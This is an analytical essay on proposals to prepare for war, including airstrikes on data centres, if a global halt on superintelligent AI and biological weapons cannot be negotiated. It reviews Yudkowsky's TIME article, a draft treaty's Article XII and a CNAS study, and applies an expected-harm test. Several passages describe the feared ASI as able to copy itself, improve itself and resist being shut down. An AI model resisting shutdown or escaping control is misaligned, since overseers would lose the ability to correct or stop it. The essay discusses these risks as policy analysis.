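# Preparing for war in case a worldwide halt on advanced AI and biological weapons cannot be negotiated

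## The proposal and the terms needed to judge it

In the debate over advanced AI and biological weapons, a halt is a binding worldwide stop to the development of biological weapons, AI beyond a set level, or both. Some supporters want governments to seek a halt by negotiation while also preparing for war, so that if the talks fail, a state or group of states can still stop the work by force. The AI they most want to stop is artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

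The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a 1972 treaty, already bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, though it has no inspectorate to detect violations. No comparable treaty covers advanced AI. A halt on biological weapons therefore means getting states to comply with a ban that nearly all of them have accepted, while a halt on AI would first require them to agree to one.

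### Enforcing a halt and imposing one

Arguments about force often slide between three situations, which differ in who has agreed to what.

Enforcement against a party is force used against a state that signed the agreement and broke it. In a hypothetical case, two great powers, Norland and Sudria, join a halt along with most other countries. Inspectors discover that another member, Estmark, is training a forbidden system in a converted warehouse. Estmark refuses to stop, and the other members disable the site. Estmark had accepted the rule and knew the penalty, and it had agreed to admit the inspectors who found the evidence.

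Enforcement against an outsider means that the parties use force against a state that never signed. Suppose the island republic of Velay stays out of the same agreement and rents land to AI companies that want to escape it. The parties cut off its supply of chips and, when that fails, attack its data centres. Velay has broken no promise, which makes the attack harder to justify. But Norland and Sudria are on the same side, and Velay has no powerful ally.

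In an imposed halt, one state or bloc tries to bring about the halt by force when the major powers have not reached an agreement. For example, Norland wants a halt, but Sudria, which is just as strong and has nuclear weapons, thinks it can build ASI safely and walks out of the talks. Norland then threatens to destroy Sudria's largest data centres unless Sudria shuts them down.

The imposed halt is by far the hardest of these cases. No rule binds Sudria, no inspectors tell Norland where the work is going on, and Sudria can retaliate. Norland also has to stop its own programme, and Sudria cannot check that it has. Sudria's government may see the halt as Norland's attempt to be the only country still doing the work.

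The proposal must be judged on the case where negotiation between the major powers fails. They would then have no agreement to enforce, so a war to stop AI would be a war to impose the halt. Support for enforcing an agreement does not imply support for such a war. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against building ASI, has drafted an agreement that allows "Protective Action", its term for sabotage, seizure or military attack to prevent ASI. States would first have to sign the agreement.

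The distinctions are not perfectly sharp. A party may withdraw and become an outsider. And if Norland signs with forty allies while Sudria stays away, a strike by Norland on Sudria is still an attempt to impose a halt, even if Norland calls it "enforcement", because the major powers have not agreed.

### Preparing, threatening and fighting

Preparation covers the plans, forces, intelligence and public warnings that a government makes ready before it decides whether to fight. A threat is a demand with a penalty for refusal. Fighting is a separate decision, which a prepared government may never make. A government can draw up plans in secret without threatening anyone, or make a threat it has not prepared to carry out.

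Public warnings can come close to threats. "We would regard a training run of this size as a danger to us" is a warning, and "close the site by March or we will destroy it" is a threat, but a nervous rival may see little difference. Warnings can therefore lead to what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke them to respond.

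A threat meant to stop someone from starting an act is deterrence, and one meant to make them end or reverse an act is compellence. Whether a halt on AI would need deterrence or compellence depends on where states set the limit. If the limit is above any existing system, a threat against crossing it is deterrence. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, is also deterrence, at least until a state makes such a bid. If the limit is below what companies in the United States and China already train, the threat becomes compellence, because the target has to give up something it already has, publicly and under pressure.

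A war to impose a halt would, in nearly every version, be preventive, meaning that a state would start it to stop a threat that may arise later. A pre-emptive attack is one against an enemy that the attacker believes is about to strike. Bombing an airfield where loaded aircraft are starting their engines would be pre-emptive. Bombing a data centre because a system being developed there might escape control in two years, or might give its owner mastery over everyone else, would be preventive. An advocate could argue that the training run is itself the attack if its product will be uncontrollable from the first day. But the advocate would need to be quite confident about what an unfinished system will do, and would be stretching the ordinary sense of an enemy about to strike.

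Another term from the theory of war, the commitment problem, applies to the first half of the proposal, the negotiation. A commitment problem arises when a bargain that both sides would prefer to war fails because one cannot trust the other to keep it later. Suppose Norland and Sudria would both gladly accept a halt. If a year of cheating would yield a lasting lead, each may doubt that the other will keep the agreement, even if both are sincere when they sign.

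### What a halt on AI would restrict

Developers make a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numerical settings, over and over, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. To a rough approximation,

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × running time in seconds.

A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), ignoring idle time. A halt could forbid any training run above a total like this and leave weaker systems unrestricted. But 10,000 of the same chips would reach that total in ten days. A limit on compute is therefore hard to enforce unless somebody knows who holds the chips, and a workable halt would also have to restrict who may make and buy them and how many may be kept in one place.

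The same sum is relevant to breakout time, which is how long a state needs to reach the forbidden capability once it decides to break the halt. A larger stock of chips shortens breakout time and leaves other states less time to notice and respond.

If researchers find a training method that reaches the same ability with half the operations, the 1,000 chips need 50 days instead of 100, and a limit that once marked a dangerous level is now too high. States would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict some research into more efficient training. Such research can consist of mathematics and small experiments, which are harder for outsiders to detect than a hall full of chips.

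Des Browne, a former British Defence Secretary, set out the supporters' case for such intrusive restrictions in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for the London defence institute RUSI. He argues that ASI differs from a nuclear weapon, which is an instrument, because it could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. He also contrasts the present with 1945, when some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely, and went ahead with the test. Today, he says, leading AI scientists report that no technical means of controlling a system more intelligent than humans is in sight. Browne had earlier joined the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and over 800 other public figures, in calling for a prohibition that would last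 until there is both scientific consensus that developers can build ASI safely and public consent. He asks Britain to prohibit ASI at home and then build a coalition for a global ban, and he does not propose force.

Browne's evidence is the testimony of experts, and he offers no counterpart to the physicists' calculation. He relies on that testimony when he argues that a ban should suit every government, because no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. Others in power disagree. Donald Trump told reporters in July 2026, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, quoted the remark in the centre's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). A government that understands the danger will want to leave the race if Browne is right, because nobody can win it. But if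 Trump is right, stopping means giving up the chance to win, and a government would want firm proof that its rival had stopped as well.

### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

No treaty limits how capable an AI system may become. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, opened for signature in 2024, sets no such limit, and appeals such as the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 do not bind any government. The UN General Assembly has set up an Independent Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Netherlands and South Korea have led consultations on military AI, which produced declarations in favour of human control. Greminger, in the same GCSP article, calls these efforts "mostly disjointed and reactive". He supports a light remedy, a compact in which states would share definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and ways of responding together.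 It would not stop anyone from developing anything that falls below the agreed level of extreme risk.

In a lecture in Beijing, Robin Geiss, the director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, called a global convention on military AI unrealistic in the current climate, as Yang reported in *‘Machine warfare is coming’*. He also floated a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define, and said he wished the United States and China would take it up. On 25 November, China's foreign minister and his Dutch counterpart endorsed stronger multilateral governance of military AI with a role for the UN, according to World Journal's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理*.

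Talks between Washington and Beijing matter most for a halt, since the major powers cannot reach an agreement without both. The two governments held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, inside their regular trade consultations, according to a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry in Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, then met in Washington and agreed to set up a safety channel, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the dialogue need not be about ASI.

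US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, set out its purpose in a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the United States and China to share practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

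Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and to keep it always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has yet explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. Even if both sides kept to it perfectly, it would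 not restrict AI training, because it only concerns who gives the orders in war.

As for the exchange due by November, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave its date as the 27th. Whether the delegations met that day is unclear.

Competition continued throughout. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations can rent in overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A halt would also restrict chips, but the American controls have the opposite purpose. Bessent told his interviewer that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation"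 of AI, VOA reported, but Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on ASI.

American and Chinese defence officials held a two-day meeting on crisis communications in Washington in early November, and another group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished days before Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of the year. These talks deal with ships, aircraft and familiar kinds of crisis, but a government would need similar channels to warn a rival about an AI training run, or to explain that it was making preparations but had not yet decided to attack.

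Neither government has proposed a halt in any of these published accounts, so it would be odd to say that negotiations for one have failed. Anyone who makes war conditional on the failure of diplomacy should explain what counts as failure: what offer a state must have made, how long it must have waited for an answer, and who decides that the talks are over.

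## Who has proposed using force, and on what conditions

Writers who accept force as a way to stop ASI have seldom said when diplomacy counts as having failed, mostly because they assume that the great powers have agreed to a halt and that some other country breaks or ignores it. One recent American study discusses attacks on China without any agreement, but its author is concerned with China getting ahead, not with a halt. These proposals therefore don't cover a war to impose a halt on a major power that has refused one.

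### Airstrikes on a rogue data centre

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the idea famous in a March 2023 article for TIME magazine. An open letter had just asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Yudkowsky thought this was far too little and called for an indefinite, worldwide stop to large new training runs, with no exception for governments or their armed forces. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as methods improved.

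He wrote only a few sentences about force. He wrote that if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would run some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

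This is an early trigger, because building the cluster is enough even if the country has not trained anything. The evidence is whatever the intelligence services have. Yudkowsky did not say who would judge that evidence, whether the target would be warned first, or who would give the order. Nobody should expect a magazine article to be as detailed as a treaty, but a government would need to answer these questions before it could adopt the policy.

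Yudkowsky later clarified that he did not mean nuclear first use. The attackers would therefore use conventional weapons, and the nuclear danger would come from a target or its ally retaliating with nuclear weapons. This rebuts the charge that he wanted to start a nuclear war, but it does not reduce the risk, because the attackers would still have to go ahead knowing that the response might be nuclear.

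It is less clear which countries Yudkowsky had in mind. "A country outside the agreement" sounds like Velay, the small island that rents land to AI companies. But bombing Velay carries little nuclear risk unless a nuclear power protects it, so his sentence about a nuclear exchange makes more sense if the target could be as strong as Sudria. Some early readers pictured American bombs falling on Chinese data centres and called the plan suicidal, while others pictured a small state or a terrorist group that Beijing would also want to stop. The second reading fits the rest of the article better, because Yudkowsky asked for immediate multinational agreements and wrote that China would need to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. He did not say what should happen if China saw this and refused anyway.

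### Force by the signatories

Yudkowsky returned to the question with Nate Soares, the institute's president, after they published a book on the dangers of ASI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in 2025. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they argue that no country would reject a ban if it understood the threat. They think people who expect a country to defect are imagining leaders who see a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Some leaders might accept those odds. Yudkowsky and Soares think the real odds are much worse, because nobody is close to being able to control an ASI and so nobody could gain the wealth and power.

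They would use threats to deter a leader who remains unconvinced. They imagine that the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all believe their own survival depends on nobody building ASI, and announce that they will treat any attempt as a threat to their lives. Even a leader who disagreed would probably not want to defy that coalition. If a state continued despite international pressure, the signatories might have to use military force. The supplement accepts limited military action, "or even war, if a non-compliant nation chooses to escalate".

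This proposal allows force later than the TIME article does, because the state must first have resisted pressure, and it gives the authority to the signatories. It also makes war conditional on what the target does. But if the signatories destroy a data centre, the target retaliates and the fighting spreads, the signatories will have struck first and could have foreseen the retaliation, even though the target escalated. A government that plans the limited strike therefore has to plan for the war as well, and decide beforehand whether it would fight one.

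Yudkowsky and Soares cite North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has never used them on an enemy, as evidence that even reckless governments do not seek their own destruction. The example supports that claim, but it also raises doubts about their claim about enforcement, because heavy pressure from much of the world did not stop North Korea from building the weapons. After a country builds nuclear weapons, others can still deter it from using them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that building ASI is itself fatal, a ban would have to stop anyone from building it, which the nuclear ban failed to do with North Korea.

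The supplement's coalition also includes China and Russia. Anyone who cites the supplement in favour of attacking China ignores the agreement its conclusion depends on.

### The draft agreement and its Article XII

Four researchers at the same institute published a fuller version in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete treaty, led by the United States and China, with a commentary on each article. Members would ban training runs above a set size, track AI chips, and restrict research that could lead towards artificial superintelligence or make compliance harder to verify. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and its only members at first would be the United States and China.

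The draft is meant to cover every country because a narrower agreement would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to sign.

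Several steps come before force. A member that suspects another of a violation raises its concern, and the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If that does not settle the matter, the Council can examine the evidence and, by consensus, call an inspection, and the host must let the inspectors in within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, require the offender to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions. The deadlines are short because Scher and colleagues hope that members will wait for a ruling before they attack. Article XII does not require them to wait, and Scher and colleagues concede in their commentary that no agreement could stop a state from doing what it thinks its safety requires.

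Article XII opens with a declaration that ASI anywhere would threaten everyone and that self-defence may require pre-emptive action under a provision of the UN Charter. Lawyers would have to settle how far that provision applies here. The article's second paragraph allows any member to act on "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is carrying out activities aimed at developing or deploying ASI in violation of the agreement, or imminently intends to. The target need not be a member.

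The word "imminently" refers to the start of the forbidden work. ASI may still be years away, and the target may not intend to attack anyone. Most Protective Actions would therefore be preventive in the ordinary sense of the terms, although Scher and colleagues call them pre-emptive.

The rules a target might violate cover training, research, and the possession, manufacture and use of chips. Some apply on a small scale. For instance, nobody may keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. An office with 20 undeclared chips would be in breach, though an attacker would also need evidence that somebody there was working towards ASI.

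Suppose Norland's intelligence service concludes that Estmark is training a forbidden system in its warehouse. Norland can take the evidence to the Council, or it can attack that night without a Council vote if it decides for itself that the evidence is credible and the case urgent. The Council reviews the attack afterward.

Force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Members should first try measures such as sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Norland would have time for sanctions if Estmark needed another year to finish its building, but not if Estmark's training run ended on Friday, and Norland may not know which is the case. Because the article also justifies early action by the speed of the threat, an anxious government could easily call almost any case time-sensitive.

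**Permitted measures and limits.** The third paragraph permits measures such as cyber sabotage, the seizure of chip clusters, military action to disable or destroy AI hardware, and the disabling of specific facilities that directly enable AI development. These measures all target equipment or facilities, which suits large chip clusters, but the agreement also forbids research that a few people might do with ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues admit that such small efforts would be hard to detect. Force against hardware would also do little to stop them.

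The draft requires attackers to minimize harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which leaves much to the commander's judgment. Attackers may not use the threat of ASI as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime, extracting resources or pursuing wider military aims. The draft bans annexation and permanent occupation but not temporary occupation, which an attacker might want if it had to find and remove chips scattered over many sites.

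**Public statement and termination.** With each action, at the start or as soon as security permits, the attacker must publish a statement in which it explains its protective purpose, identifies the activities and assets under attack, and promises to stop once the target meets stated conditions. The statement would be useful to the target as well as to the public, because a government under bombardment may hold back its strongest weapons if it believes the attacker is after one building rather than the whole country.

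The action must end immediately if the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, or if the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips or other assets concerned. The attacker can also end it based on its own finding about the threat. Since any one of these is enough, the coalition could in principle halt the fighting while the attacker still wanted to continue.

Under the eighth paragraph, members agree not to treat measured Protective Actions as provocative, and not to answer them with reprisals or sanctions. By signing, Estmark has agreed not to hit back even if its own territory is attacked, provided that the attack meets the conditions. Velay has made no such promise, so if Norland bombs Velay, the paragraph only prevents the other members from punishing Norland.

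Under the ninth and last paragraph, the Executive Council decides whether an attack met the conditions. If it finds an action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose the same penalties on the attacker as for other violations. But Estmark has to decide how to respond within hours, before any review can finish, and its generals are unlikely to assume that the Council will find in Norland's favour. And if the Council still consists of the United States and China, the states most able to carry out a Protective Action would also judge it. Each would restrain the other to some extent, but that would not protect a small country that both wanted to stop.

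Most arms-control agreements do not mention the possibility of force. Scher and colleagues state it explicitly because they think the threat is essential to their agreement and that states will be less likely to test a threat they understand. Writing it down also lets them set limits on the use of force. This argument is fair, since a strike under Article XII would have a stated purpose and a way to end it, while a strike by a frightened government with no treaty might have neither. But a government that wanted to attack a rival for some other reason could use the article to justify it, and could delay publishing its explanation by citing security.

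Scher and colleagues' precedents for attacks or sabotage are Israeli and American operations against Iran's nuclear programme, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so these cases are reasonable models for Estmark and Velay but poor ones for Sudria.

Article XII makes no exception for powerful outsiders, so read literally it might seem to cover Sudria too. But Scher and colleagues designed the agreement around a coalition led jointly by the United States and China. They expect such a coalition to draw in nearly every other country and to suppress AI development in the rest, and that expectation depends on both countries taking part.

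### Stopping China and leaving America free to continue

Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, starts from the rivalry between the United States and China. His *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, supposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is imminent or already exists. AGI means AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than artificial superintelligence (ASI). Stokes examines the choices the two countries would face when both are pursuing AGI, when one is close, when only one has it, and when both do.

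In the passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes lists ways in which a state that is behind could stop the leader. It could sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and he thinks that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He calls missiles and bombs the "final option" and describes them as the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate. These passages are more guarded than the press coverage, which made the study sound like a call to attack. According to TechRadar, Stokes suggests bombing. The article also reports him as suggesting that AGI is inevitable, but CNAS states plainly that the study makes no judgement about whether it will emerge.

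The study's main recommendations do not include bombing. The closest is a call for Washington to rehearse, in a simulated crisis, when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI programme. Such an exercise is preparation and does not commit anyone to an attack. It would still be delicate, because Chinese officials can also read the recommendation and may wonder what the participants concluded.

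Stokes also recommends that the United States be ready to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. That would leave two countries with AGI, so he is not seeking a halt. Under an imposed halt, Norland destroys Sudria's data centres and closes its own. In Stokes's scenario, Washington alone would decide to intervene against the Chinese programme, and the American programme would keep running. TechRadar asks whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres to protect itself. A supporter of a universal halt can at least reply that the same rule binds both countries, if Beijing can be persuaded of that. Stokes cannot give this reply, because he would let the American programme continue.

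Stokes's own analysis also gives Washington reasons for restraint. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would have to find valuable and affordable uses for it and might sometimes fail. He also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the fixed goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley. If the benefits of AGI are uncertain and China may not be pursuing it very hard, it is difficult to see why the United States should bomb a nuclear power to stop it from building AGI. Loss of control over an AGI would be a stronger reason to attack, and Stokes includes it among the ways AGI could change the balance of power. But an uncontrolled American system would be just as dangerous as a Chinese one, so this reason supports stopping both programmes.

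MAIM likewise needs no treaty. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, one of its premises is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had ASI.

### Supporters of a ban who stop at sanctions

Other campaigners want a ban on ASI without a military clause. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, proposes sanctions and export controls against a country that refuses to comply. Browne, the former British Defence Secretary, does not propose force either.

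Scher and colleagues would use the same measures first, so the disagreement is about what to do if they fail. They might well succeed against Velay, because an island with no chip industry depends on other countries for its hardware. Sudria makes its own chips, or is learning to, and can withstand sanctions for years. Chinese companies still train large models despite the American chip controls. A campaigner who stops at sanctions has to accept that a determined major power may go ahead despite the ban. Stopping there may be wiser if the alternative is a nuclear war, but the ban would then depend on persuading that power.

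### Which case each proposal covers

None of these proposals would use force against a biological weapons programme. Scher and colleagues mention novel biological weapons as something people might make with advanced AI, so a halt on AI would help to prevent them. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book cites treaties on biological weapons only as a precedent for checking compliance. In the TIME article, Yudkowsky considered exempting AI trained purely on problems in biology and biotechnology, but said he would drop the idea at once if it complicated matters. Anyone who wants to prepare for war over both technologies therefore has to argue separately for using force against biological weapons programmes.

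The three proposals that would use force to uphold a halt also come from people at one institute. They fit together well, but their agreement is not much evidence of wider support for the idea.

| Proposal | Enforcement against a party | Enforcement against an outsider | Imposed halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's TIME article (2023) | Not spelled out | Yes, by airstrike on a data centre, at some risk of nuclear exchange | Unclear. He assumes an agreement but does not say what to do if a major power refuses |
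| Online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book | Yes, if pressure fails | Yes, if pressure fails | No. The great powers have all agreed |
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | Yes, any member may act on credible evidence | Yes, on the same terms | No. The United States and China lead the coalition |
| Stokes's study for CNAS | No agreement to enforce | No agreement to enforce | No. The United States would try to stop China and continue its own work |
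| Miotti, Browne | No force proposed | No force proposed | No force proposed |

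## The argument for preparing, and the cost of the war it accepts

None of these proposals contains an argument for going to war to impose a halt on a major power, so anyone judging such a war has to construct the argument themselves. That argument needs five premises.

1. If nobody halts development, there is a large risk of catastrophe.
2. Negotiations for a halt may fail.
3. Force could then secure a lasting halt.
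4. The war would be less bad than the catastrophe.
5. Preparing for it now would improve the outcome.

Supporters conclude that a government that wants a halt should prepare for war while it negotiates. They apply the argument to biological weapons as well as AI, but the numbers below are for AI. They would be different for a biological weapons programme, which can fit inside an ordinary laboratory.

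### What supports each premise

Supporters think the risk is large because there is no known way to control a system much more capable than the people who built it. Some companies developing advanced AI also acknowledge the danger. Anthropic, an American developer, warned when it offered shares to the public that its models could pose a "catastrophic or existential risk to humanity", according to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*. Share offerings routinely list remote risks, but few mention human extinction. The main objection is that estimates of the risk have no track record. Engineers can estimate the rate of reactor meltdowns because reactors have run for thousands of combined years and a few have melted down. Nobody has built an ASI, so any estimate has to come from arguments, and well-informed people who have heard the same arguments reach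 very different conclusions.

The claim that negotiations may fail is easier to defend. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign in June of an arms-control agreement on AI between the United States and China, and the talks since then have not produced a limit on development. But a negotiation that fails this year may succeed later. Ferguson draws a parallel with the nuclear arms race, in which most of the treaties on testing, proliferation and arsenals came after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, including the first test-ban treaty in 1963.

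An AI accident might change minds in the same way. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gave a 62 percent chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. A supporter of preparation can answer that an accident with an uncontrollable system may leave no time for a treaty.

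People who hope force would work point to the size of the target. The largest training runs need enormous buildings, a great deal of electricity and chips that only a few factories can make. Attacks might only delay a country that hides and rebuilds, which is a question for the military evidence, but a lasting halt would be difficult even if every bomb hit. The blogger Vivek Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, argues that enforcement would mean monitoring data centres, chip factories and even electricity use, and he fears a global police state. He describes the most intrusive version, but some of this monitoring would be necessary. Under an agreed halt, Norland and Sudria would each admit inspectors. After an imposed one, Norland would have to force inspectors on Sudria, a nuclear power it had just bombed, or be ready to bomb it again.

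Those who think the war would be less bad than the catastrophe say that extinction is permanent, while a war leaves survivors who can rebuild. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, a reply to Yudkowsky's TIME article, objected that an American or Chinese airstrike on the other country's data centres would certainly start a war to prevent something hypothetical. The objection isn't decisive, because a nuclear exchange after the airstrike is also hypothetical. But VICE is right that nuclear weapons exist and that people have seen what they do.

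The case for starting preparations now is that they take years. A government that waited until the talks collapsed might not know where the work was going on, and might have no plan for ending the fighting. The objection is that rivals can see preparations and may hide or speed up their work before anyone has decided on war.

### When fighting would be worth it

The premises need probabilities, because without them someone can accept every premise and still think the war a terrible idea. A one in ten chance of catastrophe is a large risk, and attacks with a one in twenty chance of success could secure a halt, but those would be dreadful odds for attacking a nuclear power.

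Four numbers are enough for a rough test. Let c be the chance of catastrophe without a halt, s the chance that force prevents it, w the chance of general nuclear war if the state fights, and W the harm of that war as a share of the catastrophe's harm. If the catastrophe counts as 1, then

expected harm without fighting = c

expected harm with fighting = c × (1 − s) + w × W

Fighting leaves some chance of the catastrophe, because force may fail, and adds the risk of the war. It does less harm overall only if

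s × c > w × W.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack on Sudria has a 20 percent chance of leading to general nuclear war, and that such a war would be 30 percent as bad as the catastrophe. The right-hand side is then 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

| c | s | s × c | w × W | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.06 | Do not fight |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.06 | Fight |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.06 | Do not fight |

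A government that is almost certain of catastrophe should still not attack if its attack has only a one in twenty chance of working. Public debate about these proposals has mostly been about how likely catastrophe is. The chance that an attack would work matters just as much, and an expert on AI may know very little about it.

A war's chance of success would have to exceed 0.06 divided by c, which is about 7 percent when c is 0.9 and 60 percent when c is 0.1. If c is below 0.06, no chance of success is high enough, because even a certain victory would prevent less harm than the war might cause.

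The same sum gives a good argument for preparing. If c is 0.9 and years of planning raise s from 0.05 to 0.3, a war that would have failed the test now passes it. A government that thinks c is only 0.1 today might want the plans in case it later learns that c is 0.9. But the plans could also lower s by alarming Sudria into hiding its data centres, or raise w by leading it to put its nuclear forces on higher alert.

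The test leaves out the benefits of AI that a halt would prevent, such as new medicines. If b is the expected value of those benefits on the same scale, the left-hand side becomes s × (c − b), because a successful halt would prevent the benefits along with the risk. A b of 0.05 halves the left-hand side when c is 0.1, which weakens the case for fighting, but reduces it by only about 6% when c is 0.9.

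It also leaves out how long the halt lasts. If Sudria rebuilds in four years, the attack has only postponed the catastrophe, unless someone uses the delay to learn how to control ASI or to negotiate a proper agreement. Norland might attack again each time Sudria rebuilds. If each attack carries a 20 percent chance of general nuclear war, three attacks carry a combined chance of 49 percent (1 − 0.8³), which raises w × W from 0.06 to about 0.15.

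Comparing war with doing nothing is also unfair, because a government frightened enough to risk nuclear war would presumably fund safety research, try sanctions and keep negotiating. Suppose s is 0.3 and these efforts would lower c from 0.5 to 0.15. Then s × c drops from 0.15 to 0.045, and the war no longer passes the test. The test also omits deaths in a war that stays conventional, and it doesn't address whether a government may kill people who threaten nobody in order to reduce total deaths.

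### How likely a catastrophe is

The most recent large set of estimates comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked AI experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Their median estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030.

| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
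|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A war to stop ASI makes little sense unless ASI may be near, so the rapid scenario is the relevant one. However, its 10 percent should not be used in the test without adjustment. If an AI disaster killed a tenth of humanity and a nuclear war killed a quarter, W would be above 1. Setting W at 0.3 assumes a catastrophe close to extinction, which must be less likely than the broader event the experts considered. On the other hand, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to bring protective laws in time, so the chance without such laws, which is closer to what c means, could be higher.

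An older survey asked about extinction more directly. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similar was about 5 percent, and 10 percent under one wording of the question, according to the *FAQ* in which AI Impacts, the group that ran the survey, defends its methods. These answers are now three years old, a long time in this field.

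Critics thought the survey was alarmist, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a later survey in which a University College London team asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. The team concluded that existential danger was not a major concern. The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5 percent chance and still worry more about fraud or lost jobs.

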